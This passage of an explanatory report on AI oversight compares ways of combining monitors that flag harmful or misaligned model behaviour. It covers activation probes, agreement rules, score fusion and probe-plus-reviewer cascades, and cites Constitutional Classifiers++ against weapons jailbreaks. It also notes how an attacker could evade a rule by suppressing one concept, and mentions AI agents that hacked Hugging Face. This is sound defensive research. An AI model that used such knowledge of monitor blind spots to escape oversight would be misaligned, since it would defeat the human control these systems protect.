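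The rules caught between 86% and 100% of harmful conversations with the open-weight model Mistral-7B, depending on which of nine harms they targeted. They flagged between 0% and 4% of harmless conversations on closely related subjects. For comparison, Rozenfeld and colleagues trained a classifier on whole categories of harm instead of separate concepts. It flagged 35% of the harmless conversations that resembled phishing, while the phishing rule flagged almost none.

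These results are encouraging, but the false positive rates are still far too high for detecting rare events. GAVEL flagged 8.8% of ordinary conversations from one public dataset and 0.8% from another. At a million conversations a day, those rates would produce 88,000 or 8,000 false alerts. This may be partly because a long conversation gives each concept many chances to appear, and because the nine rules together act as an any-monitor rule. The harmless test sets were also small, with 500 conversations for each harm. Even a rule that flagged none of the 500 could have an actual false positive rate of 0.6%, or 6,000 false alerts a day. Error rates also varied across the paper's own tests. In a comparison of different kinds of activations, the false positive rate for online shopping scams was 14%.

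GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the nine sets of test conversations, which may have made the test easier. Using concepts and rules produced by an automatic tool, the monitors detected 76% of phishing requests from an outside benchmark. For covert advertising in medical advice, a rule with three required parts caught 73% of cases with a 1% false positive rate, while GPT-4, reading only the text, caught 24%.

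A rule like this misses any version of the harm that lacks one of the required concepts. A scammer who offers a tax refund instead of threatening the victim could avoid the tax rule. This kind of rule is also easier to evade deliberately, because an attacker needs to suppress only one required concept, whereas under an any-monitor rule they would have to keep every monitor from firing. Rozenfeld and colleagues expect suppressing a concept to be difficult, since removing the threat weakens the scam, but they leave such attacks to future work.

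### An internal monitor and a hand-written check

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, compared the AND and OR rules on a very simple task in which GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary. One monitor used learned features in the activations to detect which name the model was about to produce. The other was a hand-written program that found the name that appeared twice and chose the other one.

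Both monitors detected every case. The feature-based monitor had a false alarm rate of about 1% on familiar sentences, 3% with unfamiliar places and objects, and 4% with reworded sentences. The hand-written check had no false alarms. When both monitors had to agree (AND), the combination detected every case with no false alarms. When either monitor could raise the alarm (OR), the combination did exactly as well as the feature-based monitor alone.

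Munigety attributes the success of AND to uncorrelated errors, but the experiment can't show that. The hand-written check made no mistakes, so there were no errors for the other monitor to share, and the check alone did just as well as the combination. It had been written for the few fixed patterns that the sentences followed. GPT-2 also ranked the right name higher on every sentence in the initial test, so the monitors were detecting normal behaviour, not rare misconduct.

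In a second calculation, Munigety assumed a less reliable check, which failed on 5% of queries. He also assumed that 2% of queries contained an error, that a missed error cost $50, and that reviewing a false alarm cost $0.42. AND could then detect at most 94% of errors, and those it missed would have cost about $60 per thousand queries. The feature-based monitor alone, with a strict threshold, detected 99% and had the lowest expected cost, $8.96 per thousand queries. OR became the cheapest option when 20% of queries contained errors.

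The paper also states that AND performs better when the penalty for misses becomes much larger relative to the penalty for false alarms. Its formula implies the reverse, because AND misses at least as many errors as either monitor alone. The assumed penalties explain much of the result anyway. An operator with one error in 50 queries and cheap reviews has little reason to give up detections, while one with ten bad conversations in a million may have to.

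### Confirming heart-rhythm alarms

Hospitals provide a more realistic test, with real alarms and signals from two separate sensors. Bedside monitors in intensive care raise an alarm when the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, shows a dangerous rhythm. Electrical noise or a weak signal can make a healthy rhythm look dangerous. A sensor in an artery measures blood pressure, which should show whether the heart is pumping. The two signals have different kinds of noise, though a large movement by the patient can disturb both.

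In *Reducing False Alarm Rates for Critical Arrhythmias Using the Arterial Blood Pressure Waveform* (2008), Aboukhalil, Nielsen and colleagues tested whether blood pressure could confirm these alarms. Reviewers examined recordings of 5,386 alarms for life-threatening arrhythmias from 447 patients and judged about 43% of the alarms false. The researchers then wrote a program that checked 17 seconds of blood pressure around each alarm and cancelled the alarm if the pulse contradicted it. For example, the program cancelled an alarm for a stopped heart if no gap between pulses was longer than three seconds. Alarms for fast rhythms stood if the blood pressure signal was too poor to judge.

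They used about half of the alarms to choose the program's settings. Among the settings that lost the fewest true alarms, they took the ones that removed the most false alarms. The table gives the results for all the alarms, including those used to choose the settings. The shares of real alarms after the check are calculated from the counts in the study.

| Alarm | Number | Real before the check | False alarms removed | True alarms lost | Real after the check |
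|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 579 | 9% | 93.5% | 0% | 61% |
| Extreme bradycardia (very slow heartbeat) | 717 | 71% | 81.0% | 0% | 93% |
| Extreme tachycardia (very fast heartbeat) | 1,877 | 77% | 63.7% | 0% | 90% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (fast beats from the lower chambers) | 1,900 | 53% | 33.0% | 9.4% | 61% |
| Ventricular fibrillation or tachycardia | 313 | 20% | 58.2% | 0% | 38% |

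The check removed about 60% of the false alarms overall. Aboukhalil and colleagues report that the false alarm rate fell from 42.7% to 17.2%, but the second figure is a share of all the original alarms, including the cancelled ones. Of the alarms that remained, about 24% were false.

Requiring agreement worked best for asystole. A heart that has stopped produces no pulse, so both the ECG and the blood pressure sensor can detect it, and the check raised the share of alarms that were real from 9% to 61%. The check worked less well for ventricular tachycardia, which the two sensors don't detect equally well. The monitors could raise this alarm after only five abnormal beats. The shape of those beats on the ECG shows where they began, but blood pressure mostly shows the pulse rate, which such a short run may not change enough to confirm the alarm. This is probably why the check cancelled about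 95 of the 1,015 true alarms. The loss was 14.5% in the half of the data used to choose the settings and 4.0% in the other half.

The zero losses for the other rhythms are less certain than they look. There were only 54 true asystole alarms, so a check that loses around 5% of them in the long run could still have lost none in this sample. The check could also only cancel alarms, so it could not detect the 200 to 300 dangerous events that Aboukhalil and colleagues estimated the bedside monitors had missed in the recordings.

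Their remedy was to use the check for every rhythm except ventricular tachycardia. That would still have removed 47% of all the false alarms, without losing any true ones in the study. An operator of language-model monitors could likewise require confirmation only for harms that a second monitor can reliably detect. Even in the hospital, confirmation wasn't always possible, because only 64% of patients in the database had the arterial sensor at any point in their stay.

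In 2015, Clifford, Silva and colleagues made the same problem a public competition, described in *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU*, with 750 alarms for training and 500 for testing. The recordings came from four hospitals and three manufacturers' monitors, according to *A contrastive learning approach for ICU false arrhythmia alarm reduction*. Each recording had two ECG signals and at least one pulse signal, from either blood pressure or a light sensor on the skin. Entrants could combine the signals however they liked, so not all of their programs strictly required the signals to agree.

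*Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care* reports that the winners removed 88% of the false alarms and lost 8% of the true ones. With another 30 seconds of data, they removed 80% of the false alarms and lost only 1% of the true ones. The short delay saved most of the true alarms that would have been lost, which is useful for any monitor whose alerts go to a reviewer and don't have to stop the model at once.

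Removing 88% of false alarms makes a large difference in a hospital where more than half of the critical alarms are already real. In the running example, the same reduction would leave about 1,200 false alerts a day and 7.4 real ones. Two monitors with independent errors would remove 99%, but the hospital programs fell well short of that even though they used signals from separate sensors.

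## The case for combining scores into one decision

The any-monitor rule and the agreement rules first turn each monitor's score into a yes or a no. A score barely above its threshold then counts the same as one far above it, and a score just below counts the same as one far below. Supporters of score fusion think this discards useful evidence, and would combine the scores before applying a threshold.

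A rule that receives only a monitor's yes has to treat a score just above the threshold the same as a much higher one, though the higher score is much stronger evidence. In the bell curves from the earlier sections, with the harmless average set at 0 and scores measured in standard deviations, the bad average is 3.17 and the threshold for a 1% false positive rate is 2.33. A bad conversation is 80 times as likely as a harmless one to produce a yes. But it is only about 10 times as likely to produce a score just above the threshold, and about 10,000 times as likely to produce a score of 4.5.

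Engineers who build networks of radar and sonar sensors have studied this loss for decades. Their sensors often send a central processor only a condensed decision, which saves bandwidth but loses some performance (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997, *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*). *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems* (Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias, 1987) calculates the loss for four independent sensors, each with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate. If the sensors send only yes or no, and the centre requires two yeses, the combined false positive rate is 1.4%. If the centre can add up the raw readings, the rate is 0.1%, with slightly better detection. If each sensor instead adds one bit to its yes or no to show whether it is confident, the rate is 0.13%, so even a coarse score avoids most of the loss.

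Language-model monitors have no such bandwidth problem. A probe's score is a single number, and passing it on costs practically nothing.

### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

The theoretical case for fusion rests on a result that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933. Let x stand for all the monitors' scores on one conversation. The likelihood ratio compares how often bad and harmless conversations produce those scores:

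Λ(x) = p(x | bad) / p(x | harmless)

Suppose the operator can accept a false positive rate of at most α. The Neyman-Pearson lemma states that the best rule is to alert when

Λ(x) > t

with t set so that a share α of harmless conversations exceeds it. No other rule with a false positive rate of α or less has a higher detection rate.

Each combination of scores that the rule flags uses up some of the false-alarm allowance and adds some detections, and Λ is the number of detections per unit of allowance. If a rule flags some combinations with a low Λ and ignores others with a high one, the operator can swap them in amounts that use the same allowance and get more detections. Only a rule that flags everything above a single value of Λ leaves no swap that would increase detections. Letting the rule decide partly at random doesn't help either when the scores are continuous, as the textbook *Patterns,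 predictions, and actions* (2021) shows.

The lemma also applies to monitors that report only yes or no. Four such monitors can produce 16 patterns of answers, so there are 65,536 possible rules for which patterns trigger an alert. Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar proved in *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers* that ranking the patterns by likelihood ratio matches or beats all of these rules. They also proved that if the monitors are independent, the any-monitor and all-agree rules are both optimal, each at its own false positive rate. So someone who has only the yes-or-no answers may be right to use one of these simple rules, and the loss in performance comes from the earlier step of converting scores to yes-or-no answers.

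### Four rules with the same budget

If the monitors' scores are independent among bad conversations and among harmless ones, the probability of a whole set of scores is the product of the separate probabilities. The likelihood ratios therefore multiply, and their logarithms add:

log Λ(x) = log Λ₁(x₁) + log Λ₂(x₂) + … + log Λₙ(xₙ)

Each monitor contributes a positive amount if its score is more typical of bad conversations and a negative amount if it is more typical of harmless ones. With the bell curves of the running example, a score x contributes 3.17x − 5.02. This formula is linear and the same for two equally good monitors, so the optimal rule is to add the two scores and compare the sum with a threshold.

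We can now compare the rules on equal terms by allowing each 100 false alerts a day, which is a false positive rate of 0.01%. We assume two independent monitors of the same behaviour.

- A single monitor needs a threshold of 3.72. That is 0.55 above the bad average, so it detects 29% of bad conversations.
- Under the any-monitor rule, each monitor may use half of the budget, or 0.005%. The threshold is 3.89, each monitor detects 23.5%, and together they detect 1 − 0.765², or 41%.
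- Under the all-agree rule, both monitors can keep their 1% thresholds, and the pair detects 64%, as in the previous section.
- Under fusion, the sum of the scores averages 0 for harmless conversations and 6.34 for bad ones. Its standard deviation is √2, or 1.41, because the variances of independent scores add. The threshold is 3.72 × 1.41, or 5.26. This is 0.76 of the sum's standard deviations below the bad average, so fusion detects 78%.

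Fusion improves detection so much because adding the second score doubles the distance between the averages, while the spread grows by only 41%. Fusion would catch 7.8 of the ten bad conversations a day, compared with 6.4 for the all-agree rule. Alternatively, the operator could keep catching 6.4 and cut the false alerts from 100 to about 19.

The three rules give different results for some pairs of scores. Only fusion flags a conversation that scores 3.0 and 2.3, because neither score reaches the any-monitor threshold of 3.89 and the second is just below the all-agree threshold of 2.33. Fusion and the any-monitor rule both flag a conversation that scores 4.4 and 1.0, but the all-agree rule does not, despite the very high first score. The all-agree rule flags a conversation that scores 2.4 on both monitors, but fusion does not, because two borderline scores are weaker evidence than either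 of the other pairs.

*Hybrid Fusion for Biometrics* warns that AND and OR can make performance worse when one monitor is much better than the other. Suppose the second monitor detects only 20% of bad conversations at a 1% false positive rate. If both monitors keep their 1% thresholds and must agree, they catch 16%, compared with the 29% that the better monitor would catch alone at the same overall false positive rate. Fusion gives the better monitor about twice the weight of the other and catches 41%.

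These figures all assume that the monitors' errors are independent. If the second monitor's score repeated the first, combining the two scores would catch the same 29% as one monitor.

### Learning the weights from data

Real monitors rarely have neat bell curves on a common scale. One may give scores between 0 and 1 and another between −40 and 15. The usual practical method is logistic regression, which Brümmer and de Villiers (2011) provide in *The BOSARIS Toolkit*, a set of programs for recognising speakers by voice. The fused score is a weighted sum:

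fused score = a + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

The monitors' scores are s₁ to sₙ. The operator runs every monitor on a set of labelled conversations, and the program searches for the constant a and the weights w that give bad conversations high fused scores and harmless ones low scores, penalizing confident mistakes heavily. With 20 monitors, the program fits only 21 numbers, the constant and one weight per monitor, whereas a separate likelihood ratio for every pattern of yes and no would require estimating over a million.

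Meisner, Carone and colleagues (2019) explain in *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate*, a paper on medical tests, that this weighted sum is optimal if the scores follow bell curves and vary together in the same way among bad and harmless cases. Otherwise it is an approximation, sometimes a poor one. In an example they constructed with three very skewed measurements, logistic regression detected 18% of cases at a 20% false positive rate, slightly worse than flagging people at random. A method that directly maximised detection at that false positive rate found 34%. One of the measurements varied far more among healthy people than among sick ones, and a weighted sum can't make good use of such a difference. An operator should therefore test a fused score at the false positive rate the budget allows, rather than rely on its average performance.

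If logistic regression has done its job, the fused score is an estimate of log Λ, and the threshold can come from the costs of the two errors. Brümmer and de Villiers give the rule, with b again as the base rate:

alert if log Λ ≥ log(cost of a false alert / cost of a miss) − log(b / (1 − b))

The same rule can be used in reverse, to work out from a false-alert budget how much worse the operator treats a miss than a false alert. With two fused monitors and a budget of 100 false alerts a day, the threshold on Λ is about 750. At a base rate of one in 100,000, a conversation at the threshold has about one chance in 130 of being bad, so the operator is acting as if a miss were about 130 times as bad as a false alert. At five minutes per review, that equates one missed bad conversation with about 11 hours of review work. An operator who thinks a missed cyberattack is worse than that has reason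 to hire more reviewers and lower the threshold.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has tried fusion on production traffic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a system for stopping jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The jailbreaks in question seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange from the model's activations while the model writes its answer. If the probe's score passes a first threshold, the system also runs a text classifier, a small language model trained to judge the request and the answer together. The final score for these exchanges is

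0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

A logit is a classifier's raw score before a logistic function converts it to a probability. For a well-calibrated classifier, it equals log Λ plus a constant. Adding the logits with nearly equal weights is therefore close to the rule the lemma gives for independent monitors. But the fusion is only partial, because an exchange with a low probe score never reaches the text classifier.

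Anthropic ran the system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, and the combined score would have led to refusals on 0.05% of all traffic, or 500 refusals a day at a million exchanges a day. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of a single text classifier that reads every exchange. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system added roughly 1% to the computation on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic.

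The same announcement describes the refusal rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% of the first system. Fusion probably accounts for little of that drop. Cunningham and colleagues also tested a cascade of two text classifiers with no probe, and it refused only 0.036% of production traffic. The final system refused slightly more than that cascade but used about an eighth of the computation.

It is also hard to tell whether the final system was more secure than the cascade without a probe. People paid to attack the final system made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. At the earlier cascade's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

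Better evidence for fusion comes from an offline test on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to jailbreak a model. Cunningham and colleagues set every system to refuse 0.1% of conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chats. The probe and the small text classifier together missed fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than two text classifiers combined. The researchers chose the weights for combining scores on the test data, but this is unlikely to have inflated the result much, because equal weights did nearly as well. The test supports combining one internal monitor with one text classifier. Combining two probes on the same model might help less.

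There is less evidence on ensembles made only of probes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe reading all of the model's layers missed about 1.4% of attacks, and that probes reading fewer layers did worse. This is a kind of fusion within a single probe, since training sets the weights for all the layers together. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, instead builds an ensemble from six separately trained linear probes, on layers from 30% to 90% of the way through the model. Monitors that combine signals can still miss many targets. Gao's monitors, which used both activations and text, had AUROCs above 0.93 but detected only 64% and 72% of their targets when thresholds were set for 5% false alarms.

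### Fusion with few bad examples

An operator can set the thresholds for the any-monitor and all-agree rules using harmless traffic alone. Learning weights also requires examples of bad conversations, which are scarce. Brümmer and de Villiers recommend enough data to contain at least 30 false alarms and 30 misses at the chosen threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, getting 30 false alarms would take 300,000 harmless conversations, less than a third of a day's traffic in the running example. If the rule detects 78% of bad conversations, getting 30 misses would take about 135 known bad conversations. Ten bad conversations occur each day, but the operator can use only those that somebody has found.

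One reply is that the operator doesn't have to learn the weights. The operator can rescale each monitor's score by its average and spread, add the scores with equal weights, and set the threshold, all using harmless traffic and no bad examples. Equal weights are optimal when two monitors are equally good. With the weaker second monitor described earlier, they would catch 33%, compared with 41% for ideal weights and 29% for the better monitor alone. But if the second monitor's score were pure noise, adding it with equal weight would reduce detection from 29% to 7%, so the operator needs at least enough bad examples to establish that each monitor detects something.

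Artificial examples can also help, because the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the base rate. A training set can contain equal numbers of bad and harmless conversations and still yield the right weights, as long as the bad conversations resemble real ones. That requirement is a serious limitation for misconduct that nobody has seen yet.

Experiments with probes are somewhat encouraging. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonesty with only one to ten bad examples. Using many more harmless examples than bad ones, rather than equal numbers, raised the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate by about 9 percentage points for spam and 3 for dishonesty. For spam, adding bad examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, though adding ten or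 twenty times as many made the probes worse. A probe has thousands of weights and a fused score has only a few, so fusion should need less data. But spam is an easy concept for a language model, and a 1% false positive rate is a hundred times what the budget of 100 alerts allows.

### Fusing within each harm

A reviewer who sees only a fused score of 7.2 can't tell whether to look for a cyberattack or a lie. The system can partly fix this by showing how much each monitor contributed, which is easy to calculate for a weighted sum. Operators who want a reason they can read as a sentence might prefer logical rules. *GateWatch* (2026) builds such rules from learned features, using fewer than four features per rule on average. Over 24 tasks, the rules were 80.5% accurate, compared with 81.7% for a probe that used the full set of about 16,000 features. The best probe on raw activations was more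 accurate than the rules but offered no readable reason. These are overall accuracies, so they don't show how the rules would compare with the probes at a very low false positive rate.

Adding scores across different harms causes confusion, but the worse problem is that it catches fewer bad conversations. Suppose 20 monitors each detect a different harm, and the operator adds up all the scores. A bad conversation raises one score, while the other 19 add noise. At 100 false alerts a day, the sum would catch about 0.13% of bad conversations, compared with 11% for the any-monitor rule.

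The lemma does not recommend that sum. If a bad conversation involves just one of 20 equally common harms, and the scores are otherwise independent, the correct likelihood ratio is the average of the separate ones:

Λ = (Λ₁ + Λ₂ + … + Λ₂₀) / 20

A score of 4.5 on one monitor adds about 10,000 to the total inside the brackets, while an average harmless score adds less than 0.01. The largest ratio dominates the total, so the optimal rule is almost the any-monitor rule. The same theory supports adding scores when monitors detect the same harm and alerting on any one of them when they detect different harms.

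In practice, an operator would fuse the monitors for each harm into one score, give each harm its own threshold, and alert when any fused score exceeds its threshold. The thresholds share a budget of 100 false alerts a day, so with 20 equally common and serious harms, each may again produce five. Adding a second monitor for each harm would raise detection from 11% to 39% if both had to flag a conversation, or to 53% if their scores were fused. With four monitors per harm, the 3-of-4 rule in the previous section caught 8.2 of the ten bad conversations with about 80 false alerts a day. Fusing the same four scores would catch 9.7 without adding false alerts.

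The last figure is very optimistic. It requires a false positive rate of about one in 250,000 for each harm, and it assumes that harmless scores still follow a bell curve that far into the tail. A few strange but harmless conversations with extreme scores could use up all the false positives that rate allows. Fusion is vulnerable to them because one extreme score can push the sum over the threshold by itself, whereas an agreement rule would still require a second monitor to flag the conversation.

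Fused scores also take more upkeep. Under the any-monitor rule, a developer can add a monitor with its own threshold and tighten the others to stay within the false-alarm budget. Adding a monitor to a fused score may change the best weights for the old ones, and it always changes the threshold. To refit the weights, the developer has to run the new monitor on the saved bad examples, which for a probe means passing those conversations through the model again. The refitting calculation is small, and a day of harmless traffic is enough to reset the threshold for a 0.01% false-alarm rate. Fusing scores separately for each type of harm limits the work further, because improving a cyberattack probe doesn't change the weights for deception.

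## The case for using internal monitors only to select what is reviewed

Under the any-monitor rule, an agreement rule or score fusion, a person gets an alert whenever the monitors' combined result passes a threshold. Supporters of cascades would instead use internal monitors only to select conversations for a second reviewer. They accept that probes are fallible, but a probe takes so little compute that it can check every conversation. A better reviewer that takes more compute then checks the ones the probe selects. This reviewer is usually another language model, which reads the conversation and judges whether anything is wrong. People see only the cases that it also flags.

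The argument rests on how much work a false alarm creates. When a probe wrongly flags a conversation, a person needs about five minutes to check it in the running example, while an AI reviewer uses only some computation. With AI review, the operator can therefore set the probe's threshold much lower than human reviewers could tolerate, and catch bad conversations that a higher threshold would miss.

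### Volume, detection and cost at each stage

Number the stages from 1 to n. Stage k has a detection rate dₖ, a false positive rate fₖ and a cost cₖ per case, and both rates cover only the cases that reach that stage. If N cases enter the cascade and b is the base rate, then

cases that stage k passes on = N × (b × d₁ × … × dₖ + (1 − b) × f₁ × … × fₖ)

The first product counts the bad cases that are left and the second counts the harmless ones. For the whole cascade,

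combined detection rate = d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ

total cost = c₁N₁ + c₂N₂ + … + cₙNₙ

where Nₖ is the number of cases that reach stage k, so N₁ is simply N.

A cascade of this kind raises an alert only if every stage flags the case, so it flags the same conversations as an all-agree rule with the same monitors and thresholds. The order of the stages affects only how much compute is used. If the monitor that needs the least compute runs first, the more compute-intensive ones run on a small part of the traffic.

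If the operator loosens the running example's probe from a 1% to a 5% false positive rate, it detects 94% of bad conversations instead of 80%, under the same bell-curve assumption as before. The probe then sends about 50,000 of the million daily conversations to the AI reviewer, including 9.4 of the ten bad ones. If the AI reviewer wrongly flags 0.2% of the harmless conversations and detects 90% of the bad ones, people receive about 100 false alerts and between eight and nine real ones each day. Checking these takes about nine hours. If the probe sent all 50,000 conversations straight to people, checking them would require more than 500 full-time reviewers.

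The cascade also saves a lot of computation. If the probe uses a ten-thousandth as much computation as an AI review, which is roughly what Kramár and colleagues reported for theirs, the cascade uses about a twentieth as much as having the AI reviewer read everything. The probe accounts for only 0.2% of the cascade's computation. The operator could keep the saving, or switch to an AI reviewer that uses twenty times as much computation per conversation.

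Loosening the probe further would not necessarily help, because it would send more harmless conversations to the AI reviewer. If people can still handle only 100 false alerts a day, the reviewer would have to be stricter about which conversations it passes on to them. The table assumes that the AI reviewer's scores also follow bell curves and that its errors are independent of the probe's.

| Probe's false positive rate | Bad conversations passed on, of 10 | Conversations for the AI reviewer | False positive rate it may have | Its detection rate | Real alerts for people |
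|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.0 | 10,000 | 1% | 97% | 7.7 |
| 5% | 9.4 | 50,000 | 0.2% | 90% | 8.5 |
| 20% | 9.9 | 200,000 | 0.05% | 81% | 8.0 |
| No probe | 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 67% | 6.7 |

The AI reviewer does worst when it reads everything, because the decision then ignores the probe's evidence. The cascade also discards most of that evidence, because it uses only the fact that the score passed the threshold. An operator can use more of it by combining the probe's score with the AI reviewer's in a weighted sum, as Anthropic does in Constitutional Classifiers++. With ideal weights, this would raise the number of real alerts from 8.5 to about nine.

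### Why preselected cases are harder

The 0.2% in the example is the AI reviewer's false positive rate on conversations that the probe has already flagged. A developer is more likely to know the reviewer's rate on ordinary traffic, and the two rates can be very different.

Suppose the AI reviewer would wrongly flag 0.2% of all harmless traffic, or 2,000 conversations a day. If its errors are independent of the probe's, the probe selects 5% of those 2,000, and people see 100 false alerts a day. But the probe and the AI reviewer may make the same errors, such as flagging a security professional's harmless request as an attack. In the worst case, all 2,000 are among the 50,000 conversations the probe selects. The AI reviewer's false positive rate on the cases it receives is then 4%, and checking the false alerts takes about 20 people.

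The probe sends the AI reviewer many harmless conversations that resemble bad ones, so the reviewer's error rate will usually be higher in its queue than on ordinary traffic. How much higher depends on how often the probe and the reviewer make the same mistakes, which the next section covers. An operator can measure the rate on a sample of the conversations the probe sends, and measure it again whenever the probe or its threshold changes.

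The AI reviewer's detection rate may also rise above 90%, because the bad conversations the probe passes to it are probably the more blatant ones. About one in 5,300 conversations in its queue is bad, compared with one in 100,000 in the whole traffic. That is still so rare that, with a false positive rate of a few per cent, false positives would far outnumber the real cases.

### What the first stage drops

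Later stages review only the conversations the probe sends them, so the combined detection rate can't exceed the probe's. With a 94% detection rate, the probe misses 0.6 bad conversations a day, or about 220 a year, and these stay missed even if the AI reviewer and the investigators make no mistakes. Gao's probe missed every bad case at its threshold, so if it had been the first stage, the later stages would have had no bad cases to find.

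The loss matters most when the probe and the AI reviewer make different mistakes. Filtering with the probe loses no detections if the reviewer would also have missed the dropped conversations, but if the reviewer would have caught 90% of them, it loses about 200 detections a year to save computation. The same independence that helps the reviewer remove the probe's false alarms also makes the reviewer more likely to have caught what the probe missed.

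These misses are also hard to notice. Reviewers see the probe's false alarms in the queue but never see the conversations it missed, so a falling detection rate looks to them like a drop in real cases. To find the misses, an operator has to check conversations outside the queue, for instance by sending the AI reviewer a random sample of those the probe did not flag.

### Twenty probes in front of one reviewer

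A developer with probes for 20 different harms would send a conversation to the AI reviewer if any probe fired. The cascade therefore contains an any-monitor rule, and false positives accumulate as they did before. If each probe has a 5% false positive rate and their errors are independent, the probes together send 64% of all traffic to the reviewer, and most of the saving disappears.

If each probe has a 1% false positive rate, the probes together send 182,000 harmless conversations a day to the AI reviewer. Checking that many by hand would take about 1,900 people, but having an AI review them costs less than a fifth as much as having it review every conversation. To keep the false alerts that reach people at 100 a day, the AI reviewer can wrongly flag only 0.055% of these harmless conversations. At that rate, it would detect about 82% of the bad conversations it reviews, and the probes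 and reviewer together would catch about 6.5 of the ten bad conversations.

A cheaper arrangement would let the 20 probes together flag at most 5% of harmless traffic. Each probe could then have a false positive rate of 0.25% and would detect 64% of its cases, and people would see 5.8 of the ten bad conversations. Under the any-monitor rule without an AI reviewer, the same 100 false alerts allowed a detection rate of only 11%. This difference is the strongest reason for a developer with many monitors for different harms to use a cascade.

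The calculation assumes that one AI reviewer can judge all 20 harms equally well, which is doubtful. The operator can at least tell the reviewer which probe fired, so that it has a specific question to answer.

### Cascades in two studies

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The system treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, and as an attack if the score is above an upper one. It sends only the prompts in between to a language model, which classifies them.

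The results support the claim that a cascade can be both cheaper and more accurate. One combination of a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error on test data than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the inference cost. Error here is the weighted sum of false alarms and misses that the researchers also used to choose thresholds. They report that sending about 8% of prompts to a language model gave a lower error than using only the probe or only the language model, though the error bars are wide. They say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt their prompts to the defences.

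This cascade uses the probe alone to decide cases at both ends of the scale, whereas a probe that only selects cases for review never confirms an alert by itself. For rare behaviours, the upper threshold has little use, so the cascade relies almost entirely on the lower one. In the running example, a conversation needs a score of at least 5.2 before it is more likely to be bad than harmless, and only about 2% of bad conversations score that high.

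In the second study, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, and the probes used the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. The researchers then tested the probes on outside datasets, including medical records and posts about mental health. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe detected 43% of the high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor detected 55%. The probes needed about a millionth of the computation of the language models that performed about as well.

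McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where a false positive directly affects a user. They thought probes would do better as a first filter, because detection was much higher at false positive rates of 20% to 40%. Under the bell-curve assumption, a probe that detects 43% at a 1% false positive rate would detect about 69% at 5% and 90% at 20%. To match the 94% detection of the running example's first stage, this probe would have to send about 27% of all traffic to the AI reviewer, rather than 5%. A probe for a narrower harm may do better, but 94% detection at a 5% false positive rate is an optimistic assumption for a new kind of traffic.

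They also built a cascade, which did better than either method alone for a given amount of computation. It improved on the probe even when the second stage was a small language model that was less accurate than the probe, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. The system ranked conversations by probe score, sent those closest to the median to the language model and averaged the two scores. That makes sense on test sets where half the cases are high-stakes, because the median then lies near the boundary between the two groups. But an operator looking for rare misconduct should send the highest-scoring conversations instead. When one conversation in 100,000 is bad, sending those near the median would use the language model on ordinary traffic and leave the most suspicious conversations with only their probe scores.

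Another result suggests that a cascade could improve with use. Adding only 32 labelled conversations from the setting where the probe would run noticeably improved the probe, and with more of them it outperformed the best language model that relied on instructions alone. The AI reviewer's verdicts could supply such labels. But because they would all come from conversations the probe had already selected, they would mostly teach it to raise fewer false alarms, not to find what it misses.

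### How OpenAI and Anthropic use internal monitors

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes a four-layer automated cascade for monitoring the company's internal traffic. The cascade is meant to find misaligned models and unauthorised actions by agents early enough for people to step in.

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes. According to *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, they check the model's internal activity at every token it generates and escalate worrying signals.
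- Layer 1 is a model-based reviewer, the counterpart of the AI reviewer in the running example.
- Layer 2 is an investigative agent. Agents can generally take steps of their own, such as searching for more evidence, where a simple reviewer only judges what it receives.
- Layer 3 is an automated investigation.
- Human responders come last.

A developer might want four layers because together they can produce few false alerts without any single layer being very strict. If each layer passed on 10% of the harmless conversations it received, a million harmless conversations would produce 100 false alerts. The monitor in the running example detects 97% of bad conversations at a 10% false positive rate, and four independent layers of that quality would together detect 89%. If each layer detected only 90%, however, people would see only two-thirds of the bad conversations. The low false-alarm figure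 also assumes that the layers' errors are independent, and a harmless conversation that two language models have already wrongly flagged seems quite likely to be flagged by a third.

Deep investigation has to come late in the process because it is expensive. The AI evaluation organisation METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis when it investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a large group of AI agents. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, along with over a million file fragments. At that rate of around $300 per transcript, investigating all 50,000 of the probe's daily cases would cost $15 million a day, while investigating only the 108 or so that the AI reviewer flags would cost about $33,000. Most conversations are far shorter than those transcripts and would cost less to investigate, but the ratio between the two costs would be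 the same.

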